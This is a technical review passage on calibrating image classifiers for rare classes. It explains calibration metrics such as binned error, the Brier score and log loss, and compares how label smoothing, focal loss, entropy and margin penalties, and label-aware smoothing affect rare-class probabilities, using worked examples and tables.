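$$\text{CE}^2_{\text{de-biased}} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{conf}(b)\,(1 - \text{conf}(b))}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

For the 20 predictions in a bin, the expected squared gap is 0.0125 and the correction is 0.013, so the corrected value averages close to zero, as it should. The correction removes the bias but not the noise. Lane cites tests in which the better binned estimators needed at least 500 cases to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and ImageNet-LT has only 50.

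### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins, because they compare every probability directly with its outcome. With $p_{ik}$ for the probability of class $k$ in case $i$, $y_{ik}$ equal to 1 if the case belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ for the true class, they are

$$\text{Brier}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

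Log loss is the same as negative log-likelihood. When there are several classes, some researchers add up the class Brier scores, as Sarkar did, and others average them, as Lane does, so with 1,000 classes the same probabilities can score 0.5 or 0.0005.

Both scores also depend on how well the classifier separates the classes. Prati and Johari set out the classic decomposition of the Brier score for one class:

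$$\text{Brier}_k = \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Here $\pi$ is the class's share of the test set. Resolution is the average squared difference between $\pi$ and the observed frequency at each stated probability, so it is large when the classifier sorts cases into groups with very different frequencies. Reliability is the only term that measures calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so lower values are better.

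The blood-test example from earlier sections, with 100 sick patients among 1,000, shows how these parts combine:

| Disease probabilities | Reliability (calibration error) | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 if flagged, 0.024 if not | 0 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.205 |
| 0.80 if flagged, 0.10 if not | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.079 | 0.279 |
| 0.10 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |

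The second classifier is badly calibrated and the third is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score and log loss because it uses the blood test. A method that improves either score may therefore have improved accuracy rather than calibration. The decomposition can separate the two, but when nearly every case has its own probability, researchers need bins or a fitted curve to estimate the observed frequencies. Prati and Johari describe a decomposition that uses isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the stated probability rises.

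Almost any classifier gets a low Brier score on a rare class. Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, note that a model that always outputs zero scores 0.01 when one case in 100 is positive. It is more useful to compare a classifier's score with $\pi(1-\pi)$, the score of a constant prediction equal to the class's share $\pi$. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, made this comparison for a small chest X-ray classifier with 14 findings. Its average Brier score was 0.045, against 0.047 for constant predictions. At a threshold of 0.5 it never predicted 11 of the 14 findings, though it ranked images better than chance for all of them. The researchers attribute this to the threshold and the calibration of the scores. These results support only the first explanation, since probabilities below 0.5 may be correct for findings with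 shares as low as 0.2%.

Log loss reacts more strongly than the Brier score when a rare class's probability is too low. Suppose a class makes up 1% of cases and a model gives every case a 0.001 probability of belonging to it, instead of 0.01. The Brier score rises by less than 1%, from 0.00990 to 0.00998. The two-class log loss, which treats all other classes as one, rises by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070, and it would be infinite for a probability of zero. However, a single mislabelled case can dominate the average log loss if the model gave its recorded label a tiny probability.

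Mosquera and colleagues recommend computing the Brier score separately for positive and negative cases and adding the two, both for evaluation and as a possible training objective. This balanced score is lowest when the probabilities are correct for a population in which half the cases are positive. In the blood-test example, replacing the correct probabilities of 0.50 and 0.024 with 0.90 and 0.18 lowers the balanced score from 0.41 to 0.24, although the new probabilities are too high for the clinic's patients.

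### The test prior

Because of prior shift, a classifier that is calibrated at one class share is miscalibrated at every other share, unless all its probabilities are 0 or 1. In the blood-test example, the disease class's calibration error is zero when one patient in ten is sick and 0.26 when half are. Calibration results should therefore be reported with the class shares of the test set.

A researcher with a balanced test set can estimate calibration for another population by weighting each test case by its class's share of that population divided by the class's share of the test set. Matching the training shares of ImageNet-LT gives each image of the most common class a weight of about 11 and each image of the rarest about 0.04. The 50 test images of the most common class then account for 1.1% of the total weight, so a few unusual ones can noticeably change the calibration estimate for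 any rare class the network confuses them with.

### Measurements for rare classes

Few studies report enough to judge rare-class confidence. Mosquera and colleagues reviewed 68 articles on chest X-ray classifiers from 2019 and 2020. Of the 54 with imbalanced test sets, nine considered calibration in any form. A report on a rare class, or on a group of them, would need at least the following:

- The class shares of the training set, the test set and the population in which the classifier will work.
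- A reliability diagram of the rare-class probability over all cases, with the number of cases and the sampling error at each point, and with logarithmic axes if most probabilities are small.
- The number of class members that the probabilities predict, next to the number observed.
- The average confidence and accuracy of rare-class predictions, and how many of them there were.
- The Brier score or log loss of the class, next to the score of a constant prediction equal to its share.

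Lane's 2025 review catalogues 82 calibration metrics, most of which, like ECE, do not show whether probabilities are too high or too low. Two that do are the signed calibration error, which leaves out the absolute value, and the ratio of predicted to observed members. For the rare class with 120 members, the probabilities add up to 109, so the ratio is 0.91 and the network is slightly under-confident overall. The signed error is 0.0011 and the unsigned error is 0.0047. Lane explains that a signed error smaller than the unsigned one means the classifier is over-confident in some parts of the range and under-confident in others, as the table for this class shows.

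The review also covers the imbalanced calibration error, a metric designed for imbalanced data. It replaces the weight $n_b/N$ in ECE with $(n_b/N)^\alpha$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The exponent $\alpha$ is 1 when classes are equal in size and approaches 0 as one class's share approaches 100%. If the 990 common and 10 rare predictions in the example come from two classes, $\alpha$ is 0.08 and the error is 0.17, compared with a pooled ECE of 0.009. However, the metric gives more weight to small bins, not to rare classes, so it doesn't help when common and rare predictions share a bin.

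Pooling several rare classes is often the only way to collect enough data, but errors in opposite directions can then cancel. The 30 rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT have 3,000 test images in total. If a network predicted these classes as often as they occur, it would predict them 3,000 times. By the sample sizes Lane cites, that would be enough to detect an average error of 10 points but not one of 2 points.

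## What do label smoothing, focal loss and margin penalties do to rare classes?

The best-known calibration regularisers, such as label smoothing, the entropy penalty, focal loss and margin-based label smoothing, discourage the extreme probabilities that cross-entropy training produces. They apply the same rule to every class. Researchers have tested them mainly on balanced datasets, where networks trained on one-hot labels are usually over-confident. On imbalanced data, the same rule can affect common and rare classes very differently, because their probabilities start from different levels.

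### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with a mixture of that label and an equal share for every class. With smoothing strength $\epsilon$ and $K$ classes, the target for class $k$ is

$$q_k = (1-\epsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss is the cross-entropy against these targets, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, and its slope with respect to a logit is $p_k - q_k$. On an image of another class, ordinary cross-entropy pushes a rare class's logit down however small its probability already is. Smoothing pushes it down only until the probability reaches $\epsilon/K$, and pushes it up from anywhere below that. On the rare class's own images, the upward push ends at a probability of $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/K$ instead of continuing towards 1.

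Smoothing also changes which probabilities are best in the long run. Among many cases with the same input $x$, the average target for class $k$ is $(1-\epsilon)P(k \mid x) + \epsilon/K$. Cross-entropy is smallest when the output equals the average target, so the ideal output is

$$p_k = (1-\epsilon)\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

Label smoothing pulls every probability towards $1/K$. In the blood-test example, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the disease probability of unflagged patients rises from 0.024 to $0.9 \times 0.024 + 0.05 = 0.071$. Flagged patients stay at 0.50, which is already $1/K$. In the original clinic, the classifier now predicts 140 sick patients when there are 100. On the balanced population, where 90% of flagged and 18% of unflagged patients are sick, smoothing moves the prediction for unflagged patients closer to the true rate but doesn't change the prediction for flagged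 patients.

The average predicted probabilities over the training set shift in the same way. For a fully fitted network with unpenalised biases, the average for class $k$ becomes $(1-\epsilon)N_k/N + \epsilon/K$, a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way from the class's training share to an equal share. For the rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the average rises from 0.00046 to 0.0014, which is three times the class's training share but a seventh of its share of the balanced test set.

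The ideal output also keeps the classes in the same order, so it never turns a common-class prediction into a rare-class one. A prior correction can, because it multiplies the rare class's odds. Applying that correction directly to smoothed probabilities overshoots. Multiplying the smoothed odds of the unflagged patients by 9 would give them a disease probability of 0.41 instead of 0.18. Subtracting $\epsilon/K$ from each smoothed probability and dividing by $1-\epsilon$ before the correction would avoid this, if the network had reached the ideal output.

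*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) also tested unigram smoothing, which replaces the equal share $1/K$ with the class's frequency in the training data. The ideal output is then $(1-\epsilon)P(k \mid x) + \epsilon\,\pi_k$, and each class's average probability stays at its training share. In the blood-test example, flagged patients would get 0.46 and unflagged ones 0.031. On a language task whose classes are words, the model trained with unigram smoothing had a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) of 76.3, against 76.6 with uniform smoothing. The researchers did not report results for rare words separately.

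### The entropy penalty

Their main proposal was a penalty on confident outputs. The entropy of a set of probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. The loss rewards it with strength $\beta$:

$$L = -\log p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k\bigl(-\log p_k - H(p)\bigr)$$

The entropy penalty raises a rare class's logit on images of other classes, because the slope of entropy with respect to a logit is positive for any class with a sufficiently low probability. But this push fades as the probability $p_k$ approaches zero. With two classes, it is $0.087\beta$ at a probability of 0.024 and $0.0009\beta$ at 0.0001. Label smoothing's upward push of $\epsilon/K$ does not fade, so it raises a rare class with a probability near zero towards a fixed minimum probability, while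 the entropy penalty has almost no effect on it.

Pereyra and colleagues relate label smoothing to the entropy penalty through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on their order. Both methods penalise the divergence between the network's output and equal probabilities, but they take the two distributions in opposite orders. Their best $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 in machine translation. They chose it for accuracy or perplexity and did not measure calibration.

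### Focal loss

Focal loss, originally a loss for object detection, gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well:

$$L = -(1 - p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, proposed it as a calibration method. They show that its gradient in the last layer is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

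$$g(p_y, \gamma) = (1-p_y)^\gamma - \gamma\,p_y(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\log p_y$$

The slope for a rare class's logit is therefore $g\,p_k$ on images of other classes and $-g\,(1-p_y)$ on its own. Focal loss weakens the downward push on this logit from easy images of other classes but, unlike label smoothing, never pushes it up on such images. With $\gamma = 3$, $g$ is 1.13 for an image whose true class has a probability of 0.2 and 0.004 for one at 0.9. Common-class images are mostly easy and rare-class images mostly hard, so the balance shifts strongly towards the rare class, even though the loss doesn't use class counts.

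The link to the entropy penalty is an inequality. For $\gamma \ge 1$, $(1-p)^\gamma$ is at least $1 - \gamma p$, so

$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y \;\ge\; -\log p_y + \gamma\,p_y \log p_y \;\ge\; -\log p_y - \gamma H(p)$$

Focal loss is thus an upper bound on cross-entropy with an entropy bonus of strength $\gamma$. With one-hot labels, the middle expression includes only the true class's entropy term, $-p_y \log p_y$. This term is largest at $p_y \approx 0.37$, so the bonus pushes the true class's probability up when it is below that value and down when it is above.

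Focal loss also has the wrong minimum. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that it ranks the most probable class first but is not strictly proper, so the true probabilities do not generally minimise it. Setting the expected slope to zero for each class shows the distortion:

$$P(k \mid x) \propto \frac{p_k}{g(p_k, \gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the ideal output for the unflagged patients is 0.26, eleven times their true disease probability of 0.024. Focal loss can also make a network over-confident in its leading class. If a network with 100 classes gives its leading class 0.10 and divides the rest equally among the others, the leading class's true probability is 0.087. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* finds that focal loss can produce both under-confident and over-confident classifiers, and proposes a transformation that recovers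 the true probabilities from the ideal output.

Mukhoti and colleagues note that the problem disappears when every label is certain, because the loss is then lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of 1. Labels for rare classes are seldom certain. For example, when 24 of every 1,000 patients with the same test result are sick, no single output can match every patient's label.

### Penalising only large logit gaps

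Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, argue that these three methods all push the gaps between the highest logit and the others towards zero. For label smoothing, they prove that its penalty stays within a constant of the average gap. The pressure never stops, even when the gaps are already reasonable. Their margin-based label smoothing penalises only the part of a gap that exceeds a margin $m$:

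$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\bigl(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr)$$

If a rare class's logit is less than $m$ below the highest, the penalty has no effect on it. Once the gap exceeds $m$, the penalty pushes the rare logit up with constant strength $\lambda$. It also pushes the highest logit down with strength $\lambda$ for each class whose gap exceeds $m$. Liu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ with $m = 6$ or $m = 10$. At a gap of 6, the rare class has at most 0.0025 times the leading class's probability, so cross-entropy pushes its logit down with a strength of at most 0.0025, which the penalty easily outweighs.

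The same margin affects common and rare classes differently when the logits include the training prior. In CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the prior alone puts the most common class's logit 4.6 above the rarest's. An image only four times as likely under the common class therefore reaches a gap of 6, but an image must be about 40,000 times as likely under the rarest class to reach the same gap in its favour. The penalty will mostly raise rare logits on common images and will seldom limit confidence in rare-class predictions.

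For the blood-test example, the ideal outputs of all these losses are as follows:

| Loss | Flagged | Not flagged | Average disease probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.14 |
| Entropy penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
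| Margin penalty, $m = 6$ | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| *Correct for the balanced population* | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Label smoothing, focal loss and the margin penalty do not change the probability for flagged patients, where the shortfall on the balanced population is largest. The margin penalty has no effect on unflagged patients either, because their gap is only 3.7.

### Over-confident and under-confident predictions

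All four methods mostly lower confidence. That helps if the confidence is too high, and makes matters worse if it is too low. Liu and colleagues' test of increasing smoothing strength on Tiny-ImageNet, a balanced set of photographs in 200 classes, shows both effects:

| Smoothing strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 3.7% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 65.8% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.6% |

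Accuracy barely moved, so the rise in ECE came from falling confidence. A temperature above 1 lowers a network's confidence and one below 1 raises it, so the temperature that best calibrates a trained network also indicates whether it was over- or under-confident. On a collection of bird photographs, using focal loss instead of cross-entropy turned an over-confident network into an under-confident one, lowering the best temperature from 1.2 to 0.8 and raising ECE from 6.8% to 8.4%. Mukhoti and colleagues saw a larger reversal on film reviews, where focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ lowered the best temperature from 1.8 to 0.5 and raised ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%. In most of their other comparisons, focal loss greatly reduced ECE, for example from 17.5% to 5.1% for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100.

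None of these figures comes from a long-tailed dataset such as ImageNet-LT, on which researchers have compared uniform smoothing with versions that vary by class. With imbalanced classes, the two directions can occur in the same network. The overfitted classifier from Lyu and colleagues' model had nearly 100% confidence in every prediction. Suppose smoothing lowered that confidence to the training target, which is 95% for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 85% for $\epsilon = 0.3$, and changed nothing else. The table gives confidence minus accuracy in percentage points:

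| Confidence | Rare predictions, 15% rare | Common predictions, 15% rare | Rare predictions, 50% rare | Common predictions, 50% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16 | +6 | +3 | +26 |
| 95% | +11 | +1 | −2 | +21 |
| 85% | +1 | −9 | −12 | +11 |

On data with the same class proportions as the training set, strong smoothing nearly calibrates the rare-class predictions but makes the common-class ones under-confident. On a balanced test set, it leaves the rare-class predictions under-confident by 12 percentage points and the common-class ones over-confident by 11. Because all the predictions have the same confidence, these errors offset each other and the ECE is only 3%. A researcher who chose the smoothing strength by ECE on a balanced validation set would therefore accept this setting despite both errors.

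### The lift for classes that the network does not predict

A defender of these methods can reply that lowering a network's confidence in one class raises the probabilities of the others. When the network mistakes a rare-class image for a common-class one, this raises the probability of the rare class. Most errors on rare classes in a balanced test set are of this kind, and the rare-class probabilities are usually too low. Label smoothing helps the unflagged patients in the balanced population in this way.

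The argument is sound for log loss. If a model gives a rare class a probability of 0.00001 on one of that class's own images, the loss is 11.5. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 classes, the smoothed probability is about 0.001 and the loss is 6.9. But smoothing gives every class the same floor, however poorly the class fits the image, whereas a prior correction gives most of the extra probability to rare classes that already fit the image fairly well.

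If a population has the same class shares as the training data, raising the predicted probabilities of rare classes introduces an error. The rarest class of CIFAR-100-LT would be over-predicted by a factor of three, or more under strong focal loss. This error may be acceptable in screening, but lowering the decision threshold gives the same benefit without distorting the probabilities. The argument for uniform penalties therefore supports them as protection against extreme log loss, but only weakly as a remedy for under-confidence on rare classes.

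### Choosing the direction during training

*FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) adjusts the smoothing strength for each training example. It uses the size of the feature vector as a measure of confidence, because this varies more than the softmax probability, which saturates near 1. A small additional network uses the logits to assign each example to a mode for over-confidence or a mode for under-confidence. A larger feature vector leads to more smoothing in the first mode and less in the second. The strength always stays between zero and twice the usual value.

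Bahavan and colleagues split ECE into the parts due to over-confidence and under-confidence, and found that label smoothing and the margin penalty reduced over-confidence but increased under-confidence. On CIFAR-100, the margin penalty left 2.6 percentage points of over-confidence and 2.4 of under-confidence, while its adaptive version left 2.3 and 2.2. The margin itself may cause much of the under-confidence, because with $m = 6$ and 100 classes, a network that kept every logit gap within the margin could never be more than 80% confident. Adaptive label smoothing reduced ECE from 5.4% to 4.3% for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 6.1% to 7.5% for a 101-layer one.

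The method has no class-specific part, and Bahavan and colleagues did not test it on long-tailed data. It is therefore unclear whether the additional network would detect under-confidence on a class with five training images, which a large network can memorise.

In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) add an "unknown" class to the network's outputs. Their loss combines the focal factor with a term that rewards probability on the unknown class and grows when a wrong class has a higher probability than the unknown one. Focal loss left a 110-layer network under-confident on CIFAR-100, while their loss gave a nearly diagonal reliability curve and an ECE of 2.9% instead of 6.5%. However, a pretrained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with their loss was 91.8% accurate but under-confident, with an ECE of 5.3%. Temperature scaling did not improve the networks trained with their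 loss.

For a rare class, the unknown output removes the benefit claimed for label smoothing. The probability that leaves the predicted class goes to the unknown class, and the loss gradient pushes down every other wrong class, so a rare class that the network overlooks gains nothing directly. The approach could still help flag doubtful cases, but Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues measured calibration over all classes and did not report rare ones separately.

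### Smoothing between neighbouring examples

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, keep ordinary cross-entropy because it is strictly proper, unlike label smoothing and focal loss. Partway through training, they find each example's ten nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, then add a penalty for differences between its prediction and theirs. They measure these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. This gave a lower log loss than cross-entropy alone on all eleven of their main benchmarks.

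The assumption that neighbours should have similar predictions is weakest for rare classes. An image from a class with five training examples has at most four neighbours of its own class, so at least six of the ten belong to other classes. The penalty then pulls the rare-class probability down on the rare image and up on its neighbours. Horowitz and Gal tested this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, with settings they had chosen on the original data. They also tried two other penalties, the squared difference between probabilities and a version that gives more weight to differences in small probabilities. The results are log losses, and lower is better:

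| Network | Imbalance factor | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Squared difference | Extra weight on small probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.76 | 1.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 2.99 | 3.02 | 2.81 | 3.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| Wide ResNet | 10 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| Wide ResNet | 50 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.38 | 2.70 |
| Wide ResNet | 100 | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.88 | 3.20 |

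The Jensen–Shannon penalty improved log loss in three of the six settings and made it worse for both networks at the highest imbalance. The squared difference gave the lowest log loss in all six. This may be because the two penalties weight small probabilities differently. For nearly equal distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence weights a squared difference in class $k$ by $1/p_k$, so the same difference counts 500 times as much at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.5. The squared difference weights both equally, which leaves the small probabilities of rare classes freer to vary between neighbours. The penalty with the most explicit weight on small probabilities did worst in five of the six settings, which is consistent with this explanation.

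Horowitz and Gal caution that they used the same $\lambda$ for all three penalties without matching their sizes, so the differences may reflect the penalties' strength rather than their weighting. The log losses are also averaged over all classes, so the gains could come from better recognition of common classes, and it is unclear whether the rare-class probabilities became more accurate.

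## What changes when the penalty differs from class to class?

A penalty that varies by class needs a rule for setting its strength in each class. Some researchers set the strengths before training, based on class sizes, and penalise common classes most. Others adjust the strengths during training according to results on held-out data.

### Longer weight vectors for common classes

The argument for penalising common classes more heavily starts with the last layer of the network. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a weight vector $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,x$, so training adds a multiple of the features of every class-$k$ image to $w_k$. A class with 500 images adds to its weight vector far more often than a class with five. Zhong and colleagues argue that the weight vectors of common classes therefore grow longer, which pushes the probabilities of those classes towards 1.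 A logit is the length of the weight vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose an image lies at the same angle to two weight vectors, and the common class's vector is 1.5 times as long as the rare class's. If the rare class's logit is 8, the common class's is 12, and the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of the common class.

*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) reports that larger classes have longer weight vectors, and Wang and Yan (2022), in *Leveraging Angular Information Between Feature and Classifier for Long-tailed Learning*, found the same on CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT. To test how much the lengths matter, Wang and Yan predicted the class whose weight vector had the smallest angle to the feature vector, without retraining. With an imbalance factor of 100, this raised accuracy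 on the rare classes from 44.8% to 62.7% on CIFAR-10-LT, but only from 5.6% to 8.1% on CIFAR-100-LT, so unequal lengths explain little of the problem on CIFAR-100-LT.

*Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) controls the lengths of the class weight vectors directly, by capping them or tuning the weight decay, and reports that tuning weight decay alone beat most earlier methods on accuracy. Under extreme imbalance, a rare class's weight vector can shrink to zero, as *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found for the smallest class in an experiment with classes of 2,000, 495, 495 and 10 examples.

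*Predicted Class Correction* (2026), by contrast, reports that in models trained on long-tailed data, the weight vectors of rare classes lie further from the average weight vector than those of common classes, most clearly on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs. Measuring distance from the average instead of length probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The cross-entropy gradients for the weight vectors sum to zero over the classes, and weight decay shrinks the vectors' initial average, so distance from the average should be close to length. The training recipe may explain the disagreement, since retraining the last layer on class-balanced samples leaves rare classes with slightly longer vectors.

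Common classes are not necessarily the most over-confident, even where they have longer vectors. As evidence that they are, Zhong and colleagues plot predicted probabilities for common, middle and rare classes on CIFAR-100-LT, and those for common classes cluster near 1. Such probabilities could be justified, because networks also recognise common classes more accurately. *Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) gives more direct evidence. It estimates the temperature that would match confidence to accuracy in each class, and finds much more over-confidence in common classes than in rare ones.

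Zhao and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, but they sorted test images by true class. If a network confidently mistakes a rare-class image for a common-class one, the error counts against the rare class when images are sorted by true class, but against the common class when they are sorted by predicted class.

Which classes need the stronger penalty also depends on the test population. In Lyu and colleagues' model, the overfitted classifier was more over-confident in its common-class predictions than in its rare-class ones on a balanced population, but the reverse was true on a population with the same class proportions as the training data. A rule that penalises common classes most therefore suits the balanced benchmarks, but on a population that resembles the training data it could give the weaker penalty to the more over-confident predictions.

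### Label-aware smoothing

Zhong and colleagues' label-aware smoothing gives each class its own smoothing strength. For an image of class $y$ among $K$ classes, the training target is

$$q_y = 1 - \epsilon_y, \qquad q_i = \frac{\epsilon_y}{K-1} \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

The strength $\epsilon_y$ depends on the number of training images $N_y$. In the version that gave the best accuracy, it is

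$$\epsilon_y = \epsilon_{\text{rare}} + (\epsilon_{\text{common}} - \epsilon_{\text{rare}})\,\sin\!\left[\frac{\pi\,(N_y - N_{\min})}{2\,(N_{\max} - N_{\min})}\right]$$

which rises from $\epsilon_{\text{rare}}$ for the smallest class to $\epsilon_{\text{common}}$ for the largest. Zhong and colleagues at one point describe the strength as negatively correlated with class size, and Wang and Yan repeat that it decreases with class size. All the published formulas make it increase, as the argument about over-confidence requires.

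Cross-entropy against a fixed target is lowest when the output equals the target. The ratio of the true class's probability to any other class's is then $(1-\epsilon_y)(K-1)/\epsilon_y$. Because the softmax makes the log of that ratio equal to the difference between the two logits, the ideal gap is

$$z_y - z_i = \log\frac{(K-1)(1-\epsilon_y)}{\epsilon_y}$$

With one-hot labels, $\epsilon_y$ is zero and the gap is infinite. For CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, Zhong and colleagues used strengths from 0.4 down to 0.1, which gives these targets:

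| Training images in the class | Smoothing strength | Target for the true class | Ideal logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 6.8 |

On ImageNet-LT the strengths run from 0.3 to 0, so the rarest classes keep their one-hot labels and have no limit on their confidence.

Unequal smoothing strengths also shift probability from common classes to rare ones. In CIFAR-100-LT, an image of the most common class gives every other class a target of 0.0040, while an image of the rarest class gives every other class 0.0010. Averaged over a class-balanced sample, the target is about 9% above an equal share for the rarest class and 22% below it for the most common. Label-aware smoothing therefore acts partly as a prior correction, in addition to the class-balanced sampling that Zhong and colleagues use with it.

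In the two-class blood-test example, a network trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would ideally give flagged patients a disease probability of 0.90 and unflagged patients 0.18. With a smoothing strength of 0.3 for healthy patients and 0 for sick ones, the ideal outputs become 0.93 and 0.43, so unflagged patients would get more than twice the correct probability even in a balanced population. With 100 classes, each class's probability is distorted much less, because each class receives only 1/99 of the smoothed amount.

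### Mixup and two-stage training

Zhong and colleagues apply this smoothing in the second of two training stages. The first stage trains the whole network on the data as they are. The second freezes the layers that compute the features and adjusts only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every class. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* introduced this two-stage procedure in two main versions. Classifier retraining (cRT) learns new weight vectors, while learnable weight scaling (LWS) keeps the direction of each existing vector and learns only how much to scale its length.

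They also use mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \xi x_i + (1-\xi)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \xi y_i + (1-\xi)\,y_j$$

The network draws each mixing share $\xi$ at random between 0 and 1. Mixed labels discourage probabilities near 1. Zhong and colleagues tried mixup in either stage on ImageNet-LT with a 50-layer network. Each entry gives accuracy and then ECE, in per cent:

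| Training | No mixup | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, cross-entropy | 45.7 / 13.7 | 45.5 / 8.0 | – | – |
| cRT | 50.3 / 9.0 | 51.7 / 5.6 | 50.2 / 3.3 | 51.6 / 3.1 |
| LWS | 51.2 / 4.9 | 52.0 / 2.2 | 51.0 / 5.0 | 52.0 / 8.0 |

Mixup in the first stage improved both accuracy and ECE. In the second stage it did not improve accuracy, and it lowered ECE for cRT but raised it for LWS. Zhong and colleagues conclude that mixup helps a network learn features but does not help train its last layer. They propose label-aware smoothing for the second stage instead.

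The full method, MiSLAS, combines first-stage mixup, label-aware smoothing and a correction to batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their average and variance, which change when the second stage samples the classes equally, so MiSLAS recomputes them. It reached 52.7% accuracy and an ECE of 1.8% on ImageNet-LT.

Most of that improvement came before any smoothing. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) argues that researchers should credit retraining with any rare-class accuracy they could gain by retraining the last layer alone. By that standard, LWS without mixup accounts for 5.5 of the 7.0 points of accuracy that MiSLAS gained over ordinary training, and for 8.8 points of the 11.9-point drop in ECE. Mixup lowered ECE by another 2.7 points, which leaves 0.4 for the smoothing and the corrected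 statistics together. It makes sense to credit retraining first, because class-balanced sampling removes the prior shift between the training data and the balanced test set.

The smoothing mattered much more on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, where it accounted for most of the drop in ECE from 22.5% for LWS with mixup to 4.8% for MiSLAS. Zhong and colleagues chose the two strengths by accuracy, and each CIFAR dataset had 10,000 evaluation images and no separate test set, so the results may somewhat favour their settings.

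The MiSLAS paper reported accuracy for each group of classes, but not calibration. On ImageNet-LT, MiSLAS was more accurate than LWS with mixup on rare classes (35.8% against 31.6%) and less accurate on common ones (61.7% against 62.9%). You would expect this trade-off from a method that moves probability towards rare classes. In the plot of predicted probabilities on CIFAR-100-LT, smoothing lowered the probabilities for common and middle classes and slightly raised those for rare classes, but the plot does not compare them with observed frequencies.

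On iNaturalist 2018, MiSLAS was under-confident, with an ECE of 7.7%. LWS was also under-confident, with or without mixup. Retraining with mixup had an ECE of 1.8%, but its accuracy was 1.4 points lower than that of MiSLAS. Strong smoothing of common classes is a poor fit for a network that is already under-confident.

Xu, Chai and Yuan (2021) report less benefit from mixup. In *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective*, they find that it left networks over-confident on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100. They attribute this to mixup preserving the class shares. Both images in a pair are drawn at random, so the average mixed label still equals the training shares, and only about one pair in 1,085 contains an image of the rarest class. Their alternative, UniMix, draws the partner image preferentially from rare classes and gives the rarer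 class most of the mixed label. When a class with 500 images is mixed with one with 5, the rarer class typically gets a share of 0.99.

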